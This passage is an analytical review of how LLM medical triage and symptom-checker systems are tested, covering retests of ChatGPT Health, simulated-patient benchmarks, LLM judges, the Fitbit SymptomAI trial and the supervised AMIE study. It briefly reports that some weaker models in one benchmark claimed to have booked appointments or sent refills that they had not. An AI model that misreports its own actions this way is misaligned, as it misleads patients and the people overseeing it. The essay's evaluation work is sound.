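A remark from a friend or relative can also make a model miss a clear emergency, although Ramaswamy and colleagues found no such effect in ChatGPT Health. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave one of the newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, all 16 variants of the two symptom-only emergencies with the original prompt. It chose emergency care in 13 of 16 responses without a remark and 3 of 16 with one. GPT-5.2 chose emergency care every time.

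### The same cases, other systems

The answer format probably doesn't explain all of ChatGPT Health's errors. With the original prompt, the six models in the replication handled the raised carbon dioxide correctly, choosing D in all 12 responses to the asthma case with findings. ChatGPT Health, given the same instructions, chose D in 3 of 16. It ran on a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, which may partly explain the difference. On the symptom-only asthma case, the six models chose D in only 4 of 12 responses, so that case was difficult for nearly all the models.

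Fraile Navarro and colleagues compare their 17% with ChatGPT Health's results on the standard variants alone, where it missed one emergency vignette in four. This comparison favors ChatGPT Health because the standard variant of the symptom-only asthma case happened to be the only one of the case's 16 variants that it got right.

In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) ran all 960 prompts on OpenEvidence, a system for physicians that looks up medical sources before it answers. Two of the researchers had also worked on the Mount Sinai study. OpenEvidence under-triaged emergencies in 8 of 64 responses (12.5%), all to symptom-only versions of the prompts. Remarks by friends and relatives had no detectable effect. OpenEvidence advised more care than necessary in 68% of cases that could be managed at home, about the same as ChatGPT Health. It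 declined to choose a level of care in 65 responses.

OpenEvidence's advantage could come partly from a lower threshold for recommending emergency care. Its similar over-triage of mild cases doesn't rule this out, because the choice between staying home and seeing a doctor involves a different threshold. OpenEvidence was also tested later and is made for physicians, so the test doesn't show that looking up sources prevents missed emergencies.

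Having to choose a fixed level doesn't always lead to so many missed emergencies. The chatbots in the psychiatric test by Weilnhammer and colleagues also had to choose one and missed 5.5% of emergencies, but each message in that test had to contain all the facts needed for the decision. The chatbots' stated confidence didn't help to identify errors, since it was high every time they missed an emergency. ChatGPT Health's stated confidence averaged 79% when it was right and 76% when it was wrong.

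Marimuthu, Shraga and colleagues (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, reused ChatGPT Health's answers to the standard variants of all 39 scenarios. ChatGPT Health triaged 84.6% of these 78 vignettes correctly and under-triaged 5.1%. The 5.1% is much lower than 52%, but it is a share of all cases, most of which were not clear emergencies.

### What ChatGPT Health missed

ChatGPT Health did not miss half of emergencies in any general sense. In one scenario tested in January 2026, it repeatedly advised a patient with a worsening asthma attack to see a doctor within 24–48 hours. In another, it sometimes gave the same advice to a patient with confirmed ketoacidosis. These are serious errors if the original physicians' judgment is right, and the asthma error was consistent enough that OpenAI should have investigated it. But two scenarios are too few to estimate a miss rate for the many kinds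 of emergency users might describe.

The replication shows that the answer format can greatly change a measured miss rate, in either direction. But none of these retests tested ChatGPT Health again, so they don't show what it would have told the asthma patient in its own words, or whether it would have asked a question that changed its advice. They also don't show whether the version OpenAI opened to all US adults in July still makes the same mistakes.

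A better test would use many more emergencies, have physicians agree on the correct answer separately for the symptom-only versions, and include a level for same-day care. It would also let the system ask questions before scoring its advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose writing the patient's answers in advance, so that every system can get the same facts if it asks. For the asthma case, the script could include the peak flow reading and whether the patient was getting worse.

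## Can simulated patients and automated graders stand in for people?

Testing a symptom checker that can ask questions requires a patient to answer them. Fraile Navarro and colleagues' idea of writing the answers in advance works only for questions the writer foresaw. A simulated patient can answer whatever the system asks, and another language model usually grades the conversation. *MedPI* (2026), which describes one such test, argues that exams run entirely by people are more realistic but too expensive to repeat at scale.

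### From case file to score

The case file for the woman with the blood clot would include instructions for the simulated patient to blame a pulled muscle, and to mention the swollen calf and the knee operation only if asked. The system being tested is not given the case file. The grader, often called an LLM judge, is given the case file, the whole conversation and a written scoring guide (rubric).

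In an invented exchange, the simulated patient opens with her guess about the muscle. The system asks whether she is short of breath and whether she has had an operation lately. She replies, "Not really, only on the stairs. I had my knee done twelve days ago." The system explains that she may have a clot in her lungs and advises her to see a doctor tomorrow. The judge then checks each criterion:

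| Criterion | Points if met | Met? | Points earned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asks about recent surgery | +5 | Yes | 5 |
| Asks about pain or swelling in the legs | +4 | No | 0 |
| Mentions a possible clot in the lungs | +3 | Yes | 3 |
| Sends her to an emergency department today | +8 | No | 0 |
| Treats "only on the stairs" as no breathlessness | −5 | No | 0 |

score = points earned / total of the positive points = 8/20 = 40%

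Another system might ask nothing, mention no clot and tell her to go to an emergency department today. It would also earn 8 of the 20 points, even though its advice would get the woman to a scan and the first system's could lead to her death. The judge would have made no mistake in scoring either one. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical test, calls this kind of scoring compensatory, because points in one place make up for failures in another, and sets a threshold instead.

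### HealthBench and CRAFT-MD

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses criteria of this kind. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion has a positive or negative point value. The test contains 5,000 conversations, most of them written by models, and 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for them. GPT-4.1 grades the replies. The tested model writes only the next reply in a fixed conversation, so it can earn points for asking a good question, but there is no simulated patient to answer it.

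The table gives scores out of 100 from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). HealthBench Hard contains the harder conversations, and HealthBench Consensus uses criteria that at least two physicians validated. HealthBench Professional has 525 cases in which the user is a clinician, so it is a weaker guide to how a model advises the public.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
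| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports HealthBench Professional scores of 60.9 for Claude Fable 5, 58.1 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 52.1 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. *InclusionMed* (2026) tested newer models on the same benchmark in November. On the cases about clinical decisions, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 62.9, Claude Opus 5.5 59.5 and Gemini 4 Argon 52.8. Of the eight kinds of criteria, seven of the ten leading models did worst on gathering and clarifying information, which fits the failures to ask questions described earlier.

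The original HealthBench no longer distinguishes well between good models. OpenAI thinks it is close to the point where the remaining differences in scores are noise, and *InclusionMed* dropped it from its ranking because eight models of very different sizes had scores that were too similar.

Older HealthBench scores can also be misleading because they weren't adjusted for length. Long replies have more chances to meet criteria, so OpenAI now subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points for shorter replies. In 2025, OpenAI published an unadjusted score of 67.2 for GPT-5 with reasoning, while GPT-6 Astra's unadjusted score is 56.9. The newer model isn't necessarily worse, since at OpenAI's rate the gap would be explained if GPT-5's replies were about 1,700 characters longer.

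CRAFT-MD, published in 2025, compares simulated interviews with static written cases. Niu and colleagues report that models did worse in the interviews. CRAFT-MD predates all the models in the table, but Mohamed and colleagues found the same problem in newer ones. CRAFT-MD scores only diagnosis, so a good result on it is little evidence that a model gives sound advice about urgency.

### Ten models and 1,200 scenarios

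*PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon's health AI group, is the fullest recent test with simulated patients. It ran ten models from other companies through the same 1,200 scenarios, for 12,000 conversations in total. A program drew each patient's condition, severity, request, age, sex and personality at random, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned these into a medical record and a short patient story. The tested model played a primary care service's assistant, which could book appointments, request refills and message a doctor. It saw the medical record but not the story, so it had to find out what was wrong and what the patient wanted. Conversations could last up to 15 turns and averaged 6.5.

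Two judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, scored every conversation from 1 to 5 on six dimensions, using 102 criteria. The criteria are the same for every conversation, so new cases don't need new ones. An average of 3 or more from the two judges counts as a pass. Some mistakes, such as missing the symptoms of an emergency, require a 1 for clinical safety.

| Model | Overall score (1–5) | Triage quality passed | Clinical safety passed |
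| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.25 | 88% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.22 | 76% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.20 | 86% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.16 | 82% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.78 | 60% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.71 | 36% | 94% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63 | 47% | 91% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.45 | 46% | 80% |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.40 | 32% | 79% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.10 | 32% | 56% |

Task completion, by contrast, differed little between models, with pass rates of 93–100%. A model could do what the patient asked without finding out whether the request was safe. The four strongest models failed clinical safety and workflow accuracy in only 1–3% of conversations each. Most of their worst safety scores came from conversations in which they recognized suicidal thoughts but didn't give a crisis line number. Some of the weakest models claimed to have booked appointments or sent refills when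 they had not.

The triage pass rates can't be converted into under-triage rates, because triage quality covers whether the model asked enough questions and connected the symptoms, as well as whether it recommended suitable care. It was also scored in every conversation, though only 58% of the scenarios began with a health concern. In the rest, the patient wanted something like a refill or a change of pharmacy. Models often carried out these requests without asking about symptoms, even when the patient took several medicines or was getting worse. All ten models reliably recognized obvious emergencies.

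For a symptom checker, the 32–88% range therefore mainly shows how much models differ in asking questions before they act. It can't be compared with the 52% for ChatGPT Health or the 6.9% for Verily's system. The scenarios were also deliberately hard, with two-thirds involving several illnesses or medicines, so the rates don't describe ordinary use.

### Agreement within one point

To check the judges, eight clinicians scored 75 of the conversations without seeing the judges' scores or the models' names. Three clinicians scored clinical safety, triage and helpfulness, and the other five scored the remaining dimensions. Vatanparvar and colleagues report "adjacent agreement", meaning that the judges' and clinicians' average scores differed by no more than one point, in 79–93% of these conversations. Agreement was highest for conversational quality and lowest for clinical safety.

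Scores within one point of each other count as agreement, but one point can separate a pass from a fail, as when the clinicians give a conversation 3 and the judges give it 2. Raters can also easily agree this closely by chance. Two who picked at random from the five scores would be within one point of each other 52% of the time.

Adjacent agreement is weakest as a measure when dangerous cases are rare. If clinicians gave 98 of 100 conversations a 4 or 5 and the two dangerous ones a 1, a judge that gave every conversation a 4 would have 98% adjacent agreement and miss both dangerous ones. Vatanparvar and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing extra conversations with very low and very high scores. A safety test still needs a more direct measure of how often the judges fail the conversations that clinicians failed.

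On clinical safety, 79% agreement means that scores differed by more than a point in about 16 of the 75 conversations. The judges were usually stricter, by 0.95 points on average. Vatanparvar and colleagues consider this desirable because a strict judge is more likely to flag a problem than to miss one. That is reasonable, but a judge that is strict on average can still overlook particular dangers, for instance by penalizing clumsy wording and missing a drug interaction.

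Individual clinicians' scores for triage quality were within a point of each other 70% of the time, while the automated judges' average score was within a point of the clinicians' average 84% of the time. The higher figure doesn't show that the judges are more reliable than a clinician, because averages vary less than individual scores. The researchers refined the rubric after studying where judges and clinicians disagreed. If the published figures come from the refined version, agreement on new conversations could be lower.

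People have checked other tests too. HealthBench's developers compared GPT-4.1's grading with physicians' judgments, and five experts reviewed 120 of Niu and colleagues' simulated consultations.

### Do judges favour their own family?

A model used as a judge may give higher scores to answers written in a style like its own, even when the name of the model that wrote them is hidden. The two judges in *PatientAgentBench* were also among the ten tested models, and they ranked first and second. Averaging their scores doesn't fully solve the problem, because if each judge favours its own model family, Claude and GPT models both gain an advantage over Gemini and Qwen.

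The rest of the ranking suggests any such effect was limited. Claude Haiku 4.5 finished behind both Gemini models, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B came eighth. The researchers also had good reason to choose these judges, since weaker models agreed less with clinicians.

GPT graders may also have favoured GPT models in *InclusionMed*. They graded both of its reasoning tests, on which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol came first and second, with 58.7 and 58.3 against 55.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. On the three task-completion tests, which check at least part of the work against stored records or reference results, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 44.7 and GPT-6 Astra 36.1. Favouritism could explain this pattern, but so could a real difference in what the models are good at. A tester could investigate by having a judge from a third model family regrade the same answers, or by checking whether judges' scores exceed clinicians'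 scores by a wider margin for models from the judge's own family. OpenAI's comparison with Claude and Gemini on HealthBench Professional has the same weakness, because GPT-5.4 graded the answers.

### How an average hides a dangerous conversation

The overall score in *PatientAgentBench* is a weighted average of the six dimensions, and clinical safety has the largest weight, 2.0 out of a total of 8.3. A conversation with the lowest possible safety score and full marks for everything else gets (2.0 × 1 + 6.3 × 5) / 8.3 = 4.04. Six of the ten models have a lower average score. Averaging the judges' scores can also hide a danger. If one judge detects a missed emergency and gives a 1, but the other misses it and gives a 5, the average is 3 and the conversation passes.

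Vatanparvar and colleagues state that the overall score is for ranking models and is not a safety gate, and advise looking at each dimension separately. Even the pass rate for clinical safety makes failures look rarer, because judges give a 4 by default when a conversation offers little to test. In its mental health tests with simulated users, OpenAI checks every reply in a conversation but reports the share of replies that were safe, so a conversation with one dangerous reply among 20 would still score 95%.

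When failures are rare, a judge's errors can also outnumber them. Suppose 12 of 1,200 conversations contain dangerous advice, and the judge catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. It flags about 11 dangerous conversations and 59 safe ones, so the measured failure rate is nearly 6% when the true rate is 1%. A judge that never flagged a safe conversation but caught only half of the dangerous ones would measure 0.5%. The 1–3% for the strongest models could therefore be too high or too low.

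Clinicians can check an automated judge by reading every conversation it flags and a random sample of those it passes. If they found no dangerous advice in a sample of 300 passed conversations, they could be 95% confident that the rate among all passed conversations was below about 1%, by the same calculation used earlier for missed emergencies. For the strongest models in *PatientAgentBench*, they would need to read only 12 to 24 conversations per model to cover all the safety failures.

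### What large numbers make possible

Simulated patients allow tests that would be too large to run easily with people, and some failures appear only when many cases are tested. In *Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts*, Auger and Scott (2026) created 1,000 simulated headache patients, with 33 diagnoses among them. A simulated doctor asked each patient between 20% and 100% of 40 standard questions, always in the same words. A language model wrote the patients' answers and varied seven traits, including wordiness, command of English and health literacy. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini then read the transcripts.

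With complete histories, GPT-5.2 included the correct diagnosis in its list 97.5% of the time. Its lists stayed at about 5.3 diagnoses when it had only a fifth of the information, although it should have been less certain. It declined to make only 14% of decisions about scans and lumbar punctures, up from 5% with complete histories. For emergencies that threatened life or sight, GPT-5-mini advised self-care or routine follow-up in up to 55% of cases.

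GPT-5.2's urgency advice was also less safe for women than for men (odds ratio 3.2). A few dozen written cases would probably be too few to detect such a difference, and researchers could rarely hold the questions constant in real consultations. However, neither tested model could ask questions, so the results show how models handle missing information but not how well they would have obtained it.

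Simulated tests are also easy to repeat whenever a company updates its model. *PatientAgentBench* can generate new scenarios on demand, so a model can't have memorized the answers. But the test set-up has to stay the same. OpenAI first published a HealthBench Professional score of 63.4 for GPT-6 Astra, then corrected it to 64.7 because it had configured the test wrongly.

Repeated testing can also lead developers to optimize an assistant for the test. Vatanparvar and colleagues used their results to rewrite one assistant's instructions, which raised its overall score by 0.21 and its pass rates to nearly 99% on every dimension. Some of that gain may be real, since the new instructions included screening for symptoms. But an assistant will do well on a rubric it was built around, so only new cases and fresh clinical review can show whether its advice is safer.

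### Are simulated patients like real ones?

Clinicians rated the conversations in *PatientAgentBench* 4.78 out of 5 for realism and the patients' records 4.91, though they noticed a few slips, such as a patient who wrote of "crisis level symptoms". These ratings show that clinicians found the conversations plausible, but they don't show that real patients behave this way. A fluent, complete and consistent account can look natural in a single conversation and still be unusual among real users.

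The interviews are easier because the simulated patients are told to begin with their most pressing concern and not to give up early if the assistant is only partly helpful. The woman with the blood clot didn't know which of her symptoms was most pressing. Some real users leave early or type a single word, like the person who told the Fitbit agent only "Fatigue". Just over half of the simulated patients were designed to be cooperative, and each kept the same personality throughout, although a real person might become more anxious after bad news.

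Researchers can make simulated patients more difficult, as Luo and colleagues did. *The Dialogue That Heals* (2025), which uses 3,000 simulated patients, criticizes some earlier tests for treating the patient as a fixed source of information. In *PatientAgentBench*, skeptical, stoic and terse patients lowered triage scores the most, and GPT-5.5's average score differed by 0.79 points between the personality types on which it did best and worst. This shows that a model is sensitive to how patients behave, but its overall score still depends on the mix of personalities, which the researchers chose.

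None of these tests gave the same cases to human patients to see whether the models would get the same scores. A company with its own users could at least compare how simulated and real patients behave. With permission, it could sample real conversations and measure message length, how often people answer only part of a question, and how often they stop replying before they get any advice. It could then adjust the simulated patients until they roughly matched real ones on these measures. It would also need to interview some real patients afterwards to find out which facts they left out.

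## What happens when real patients use these systems?

Simulated patients nearly always finish the conversation, but most people who enrolled in the Fitbit trial of SymptomAI did not. Breda and colleagues ran the trial for Google from June 2025 to April 2026. About 40,000 people enrolled, and only 13,917 completed at least one conversation. Of those, 1,228 reported a diagnosis from a clinician, and physicians reviewed 517 of these cases. Even with this dropout, the researchers describe the trial as the largest test of an LLM interviewing people about their own symptoms.

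### Five interview styles

The trial randomly assigned each user to one of five versions of the agent, all running on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

| Version | Who chose the questions | When it listed diagnoses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base | Mostly the user, as in an ordinary chatbot | No fixed point |
| Fixed questions | The researchers, with a set list | At the end |
| Flexible questions | The researchers set the topics, and the model could skip irrelevant ones | At the end |
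| Dynamic, live list | The model | After every reply |
| Dynamic, final list | The model | At the end |

All four guided versions did better than the base version, with top-5 accuracy 28% higher on average. The two versions with set questions or topics scored 77.5% combined, compared with 72.1% for the two dynamic versions, a difference that could be due to chance. The dynamic versions also included an instruction to favour "specificity over prevalence", which is close to an instruction to neglect base rates.

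Asking more questions probably explains much of the advantage, but the guided versions were also told to list five diagnoses. The base version had to give a list of any length, and some of its conversations ended without one. A top-5 measure favours versions that always list five. The physicians also reviewed only conversations that contained enough information for a plausible list and came from users who had reported a usable diagnosis. These exclusions came after random assignment, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than interview style.

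### What the odds ratio of 2.56 means

For each of the 517 conversations, two family physicians read the transcript with SymptomAI's diagnoses removed, and each listed five diagnoses. A third physician ranked their lists and SymptomAI's without knowing who had written each one. SymptomAI's list ranked first in more than half of cases, compared with the one third expected by chance. The third physician then checked each list for the patient's reported diagnosis. According to the methods section, the physician had already learned which list was SymptomAI's before this step, although Breda and colleagues describe it as blinded too.

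The odds ratio compares SymptomAI with one of the two physicians, picked at random for each case:

odds ratio = cases only SymptomAI got right / cases only the physician got right = 2.56

When only one of the two lists contained the diagnosis, it was SymptomAI's in 72% of cases (2.56/3.56). This excludes cases that both got right or both got wrong, so the 2.56 ratio doesn't mean that SymptomAI was 2.56 times as accurate.

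The physicians could not question or examine the patient, or look anything up. They did about as well as SymptomAI when they felt confident in their lists and worse when they didn't, but an unsure physician would normally ask another question. Breda and colleagues reply that SymptomAI also did better on the conversations with the most complete information, which is a fair point about ranking. Still, the study compared the model with three physicians reading the model's interviews, so it doesn't show that the system does better than a visit to a doctor.

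### The users who never reported a diagnosis

The accuracy figures exclude more than nine in ten of the people who completed a conversation because they reported no usable diagnosis. Some had not seen a clinician, and the app asked them again only once, two weeks later. Someone in hospital after bad advice might well not answer. Other users already had a diagnosis when they started, which may have shaped how they described their symptoms.

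Breda and colleagues checked whether age, sex, weight or type of illness predicted which users would report a diagnosis, and found only a weak relationship. But they took the type of illness from SymptomAI's own top diagnosis. If SymptomAI mistook a user's heart attack for indigestion, that user would be counted as having indigestion, so the check can't show whether SymptomAI was wrong more often for users who didn't report a diagnosis.

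An LLM judge extended the scoring to all 1,228 reported diagnoses. Top-5 accuracy was 72.6% and top-1 accuracy was 43.2%, though these figures may be slightly too high because the judge accepted some matches that physicians rejected. Top-5 accuracy was 90% for mental health conditions but 70% for the 105 users with conditions of the heart and circulation. In a separate panel of 1,509 people from the general US population, top-5 accuracy was 77.7%. These people had filled in a questionnaire about a past illness, and the researchers rewrote their answers as a chat. The result therefore supports the system's ranking of diagnoses in a wider population, but the panel did not test how well the system interviews patients.

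### Emergencies in the Fitbit trial

A correct list of diagnoses can come with unsafe advice, and the trial does not report an under-triage rate. According to the prompts in the appendix, all four guided versions had to end their answers with a section headed "Urgent Medical Attention" and recommend immediate care if the symptoms or a listed diagnosis clearly called for it. The base version had no such instruction, though it could still give a warning unprompted.

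The model was supposed to give the warning only after an interview that could take six turns. No prompt included an instruction to stop the interview if someone described crushing chest pain. Three of the prompts also instructed the model to apologize and say that it couldn't list any conditions if the user had answered none of its questions after six turns. That reply included no advice about urgency, even though a person too ill to type properly could receive it.

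One printed conversation shows how vague the warning could be. The user has had cloudy urine and a constant need to urinate for three days, with pain of 3 out of 10. The model lists a urinary tract infection first and advises medical attention "as soon as possible", which could mean an emergency department tonight or an appointment tomorrow.

The physicians also rated the potential harm of each conversation, but the paper gives those ratings only in a summary chart. The paper doesn't describe any live monitoring or report whether anyone delayed care or came to harm. Users had agreed to take part in an observational study that was not meant to provide care.

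### A physician watching every conversation

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a different Google system under much closer supervision. AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) interviewed 100 patients by text up to five days before an urgent appointment at a Boston primary care clinic. It then gave them possible diagnoses to discuss with their clinician, who received the transcript.

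A physician watched each conversation live through a shared screen. The physician had to stop it if there was an immediate risk of harm to the patient or someone else, if the AI caused the patient serious distress, if the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. Afterwards, the physician talked to the patient and corrected any mistakes.

Supervisors did not have to stop any of the 100 conversations. By the calculation used earlier for missed emergencies, that is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Supervisors spoke up in three cases. One asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient did not have. Another explained when the patient should seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. In October 2026, Google announced that *The Lancet* had published the study (Schaekermann,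 *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*, 2026). According to a news report from the same week, Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), supervisors corrected or added to up to six conversations.

Two of the three remarks concerned emergencies, although clinic staff had already screened out anyone who seemed to need emergency care. The study also excluded pregnancy and mental health complaints. No participant was sent to an emergency department, so the study doesn't show whether AMIE can safely send real patients there, as Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge. Every patient also had an appointment within days, when a clinician could catch what AMIE had missed. Someone using a chatbot at home usually has neither the screening nor the appointment.

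The evidence on diagnosis is stronger than in the Fitbit trial. Three physicians reviewed each patient's medical record eight weeks after the visit to establish the final diagnosis, which a test had confirmed in 46 of the 98 patients who kept their appointments. AMIE's list of up to seven conditions included the diagnosis, or something very close to it, in 90% of cases. The diagnosis was among the first three in 75% and came first in 56%.

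Before giving its list, AMIE also summarized what it had understood and invited the patient to correct it. A check like this could have caught the false denial of breathlessness in the woman with the blood clot. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the check helped.

Other services have used lighter supervision. The table follows Brodeur and colleagues' descriptions, except for SymptomAI.

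| System | Supervision |
| --- | --- |
| AMIE | A physician watches live and can stop the conversation |
| Mo, a chatbot from the health company Alan | A physician rates every reply within 15 minutes |
| Therabot, a therapy chatbot | Staff monitor all replies and contact the patient if one is inappropriate or there is an immediate safety concern |
| SymptomAI | No live monitoring described |

Brodeur and colleagues report that supervisors rarely had to intervene with Mo or Therabot either. These low rates come from supervised services, and a 15-minute delay could matter if the patient is having a stroke. Patients who know a physician is watching may also behave differently. Those in the AMIE study were probably less likely to challenge the system with things they had read online.

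### From advice to action

People often turn to AI when they can't decide whether to see a doctor, so its answer could sway them either way. Interviewees in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) used it for symptoms that worried them but didn't seem clearly serious, especially at night or when they were alone. Long waits and difficulty getting time off work were also reasons they used it.

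Many people with alarming symptoms do not plan to seek help. *The potential of virtual triage AI to improve early detection* (2024) examined 12,000 interviews with an older kind of checker. Among users who reported symptoms of any of five life-threatening conditions, 53.5% had not planned to seek urgent care, and 33.5% had not planned to seek any care. Some may have answered the question about their plans without thinking, and alarming symptoms often have a harmless cause.

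It is harder to establish whether advice changes what people do. In *Association of Use of Online Symptom Checkers With Patients' Plans*, Winn, Somai and colleagues (2019) noted how little evidence there was on this, and their own study of Buoy Health chatbot users measured what patients planned to do rather than what they did. A study by Cotte and colleagues also followed the care people actually received. According to Xi's (2026) summary for *2 Minute Medicine*, it found that an AI self-assessment platform made patients less uncertain and led to more appropriate use of care. The finding about use of care matters more for safety, because patients who have been wrongly reassured are also less uncertain. The results may not apply to LLMs, since "AI" also covers older symptom checkers.

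Most of the evidence on LLM chatbots is still about what people intend to do. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* (2026), a review, reports that people intend to follow a chatbot's advice less than a physician's. That could protect them from bad advice but also keep them from acting on good advice.

An example with partly invented numbers shows how both effects can occur at once. Suppose that 1,000 users have an emergency and 465 of them already plan to seek urgent care, the share implied by the 2024 study. The checker gives the right advice to 90% of these 465 users and to 90% of the other 535. Among users who get the right advice, everyone who already planned to seek care does so, as do 60% of those who had not planned to. Among users who get the wrong advice, half of those who planned to seek care stay home, and those who had not planned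 to seek care still don't.

newly persuaded to go: 535 × 0.9 × 0.6 = about 289

wrongly persuaded to stay: 465 × 0.1 × 0.5 = about 23

With the checker, about 731 people get urgent care instead of 465, but 23 people would have been better off without it. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) describes a lawsuit alleging this kind of harm. A Florida man says that ChatGPT's advice discouraged him from getting treatment and that he nearly died of a pulmonary embolism. In another suit, the family of a Seattle woman with epilepsy alleges that she died after tapering off her medication and that ChatGPT had given her dangerous advice. These are allegations, and individual cases can't show how often such harm occurs or how many people the same product has helped.

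In the example, following the right advice matters as much as getting it. If 80% of the undecided users followed it instead of 60%, about 96 more people would get urgent care. Raising the checker's accuracy from 90% to 95% would add only about 28. If a clear instruction such as "go to an emergency department now" makes users more likely to go, it might save more people than a better diagnosis would.

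Patients can also misunderstand good advice and fail to benefit from it. "Go if it gets worse" is little use to someone who doesn't know what worse would look like. When the advice is bad, patients can still avoid harm by asking a relative or a pharmacist, or by going to hospital anyway because they feel dreadful. That requires some distrust of the system, so greater trust doesn't always make patients safer.

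In the AMIE study, patients' attitudes to AI improved after the conversation and most would have used AMIE again, although fewer than half found it honest and trustworthy. AMIE's internal confidence rose during the conversation whether or not its final list of possible diagnoses was right, so patients would have had trouble using its certainty to judge when to trust it.

### What a trial should record

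Neither study shows whether patients fare better with these systems than without them. Finding out would require a trial that randomly assigns people either to use the checker or to do what they would otherwise have done, such as searching the web or calling a helpline, and then follows everyone, including people who abandon the conversation.

| Outcome | What to record | A likely mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
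| Time to care | Hours from the start of the episode to the first contact with a clinician | Averaging over all users, most of whom have minor illnesses |
| Missed emergencies | People with an emergency who did not get emergency care in time | Counting only those who answer a follow-up survey |
| Needless visits | Visits that a panel considers unnecessary given what was known beforehand | Counting every visit with normal test results as needless |
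| Harm | Deaths, complications and admissions that better advice could have prevented | Leaving out harm from treatment advice, such as stopping a medicine |

For each missed emergency, the researchers should also record what the checker advised, what the patient understood and what the patient did. If the advice was right but the patient stayed home, a better model won't help. Medical records are a better source than surveys for what happened afterwards, but people who never seek care may leave no record, so the researchers would have to contact them directly.

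Such a trial would have to be large. If one in five people with an emergency normally fails to get care in time and a checker could halve that share, detecting the difference reliably (with 80% statistical power) would take about 200 emergencies in each group. If 0.5% of symptom checks concern an acutely life-threatening problem, as Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues assume, each group would need about 40,000 people. At that rate, the 13,917 people in the Fitbit trial would have included about 70 with an emergency, spread over five versions, and the 1,228 with a diagnosis would have included only about six.

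A trial would cost less if it recruited people who contact an urgent care line. About 7% of contacts with Germany's medical on-call service were emergencies, and at that rate the trial would need roughly 2,900 people per group. But these people have already decided to seek help, so the trial would provide less evidence about undecided users at home, whom a checker could help or harm most.

Supervision makes the results harder to interpret. If a physician sends a patient to hospital, the outcome no longer shows what would have happened with the checker alone. Researchers can partly solve this by saving the checker's advice before anyone corrects it and having a panel judge whether following it would have been dangerous. In the AMIE study, the case of the patient who needed to be told when to seek emergency care would then count as a possible safety failure, even though nobody stopped the conversation.

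## What should be shown before release, and who requires it?

A trial large enough to show whether patients do better with a symptom checker would need tens of thousands of people, who would have to use the system before anyone knew the result. A company that wants to release one therefore has to argue from smaller pieces of evidence. A safety case combines this evidence into a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

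### Building the argument

A safety case starts with the stated use, because that determines what can go wrong. According to Patwardhan, Verily's assistant is for adults with symptoms who consult it remotely through a mobile app. This excludes children, whose danger signs differ. A general chatbot has no such limit, so its safety case would have to cover a parent asking about a feverish baby, or show that the chatbot recognizes such questions and refers the user elsewhere.

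Next, the company lists the hazards, meaning the ways the system could contribute to harm. These include missed questions, misread denials, bad rankings and overly mild advice, as well as hazards created by the safeguards themselves. In the Fitbit trial, for example, some prompts called for an apology with no advice on urgency for unanswered interviews.

The company then estimates how severe each harm would be and how likely. For the false denial that hid the woman's breathlessness, severity is easy to judge, because an untreated clot can kill. Likelihood takes a chain of estimates. Suppose that 0.5% of symptom checks concern a life-threatening problem, as Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues assume. In one in ten of those, the patient gives a hedged answer about an important symptom. The system records 5% of the hedged answers as a plain no, and 40% of these mistakes make the advice too mild.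 Three in four patients follow the advice, as in the earlier study of checker users. For a million symptom checks, that gives

1,000,000 × 0.005 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.75 = 7.5

so seven or eight people would stay at home with an emergency because of this one hazard. The three middle rates are invented, and a company would have to measure them. At ten million checks a week, the same rate would mean 75 people a week, so a hazard can be very unlikely for each user and still do a lot of harm.

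The entry for this hazard might look like this:

| Hazard | Cause | Possible harm | Control | Test | Acceptance limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The system records a real symptom as denied | A hedged answer, such as "Not really, only on the stairs" | A patient with an embolism stays at home and dies | Store the patient's own words, and read back any denial that would make the advice milder | Simulated dialogues with hedged answers about red flags; clinicians compare the record with the case file | Reversal rate below 1%, with 95% confidence |

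Cutting the rate of false denials from 5% to 1% would lower the estimate from 7.5 people to 1.5. To show that the system meets the 1% limit, the company would need to test about 300 different dialogues if none produced a false denial, or about 475 if one did. The opposite mistake, recording a denied symptom as present, needs its own entry. Its limit could usually be looser, except where the false symptom would point to a harmless cause.

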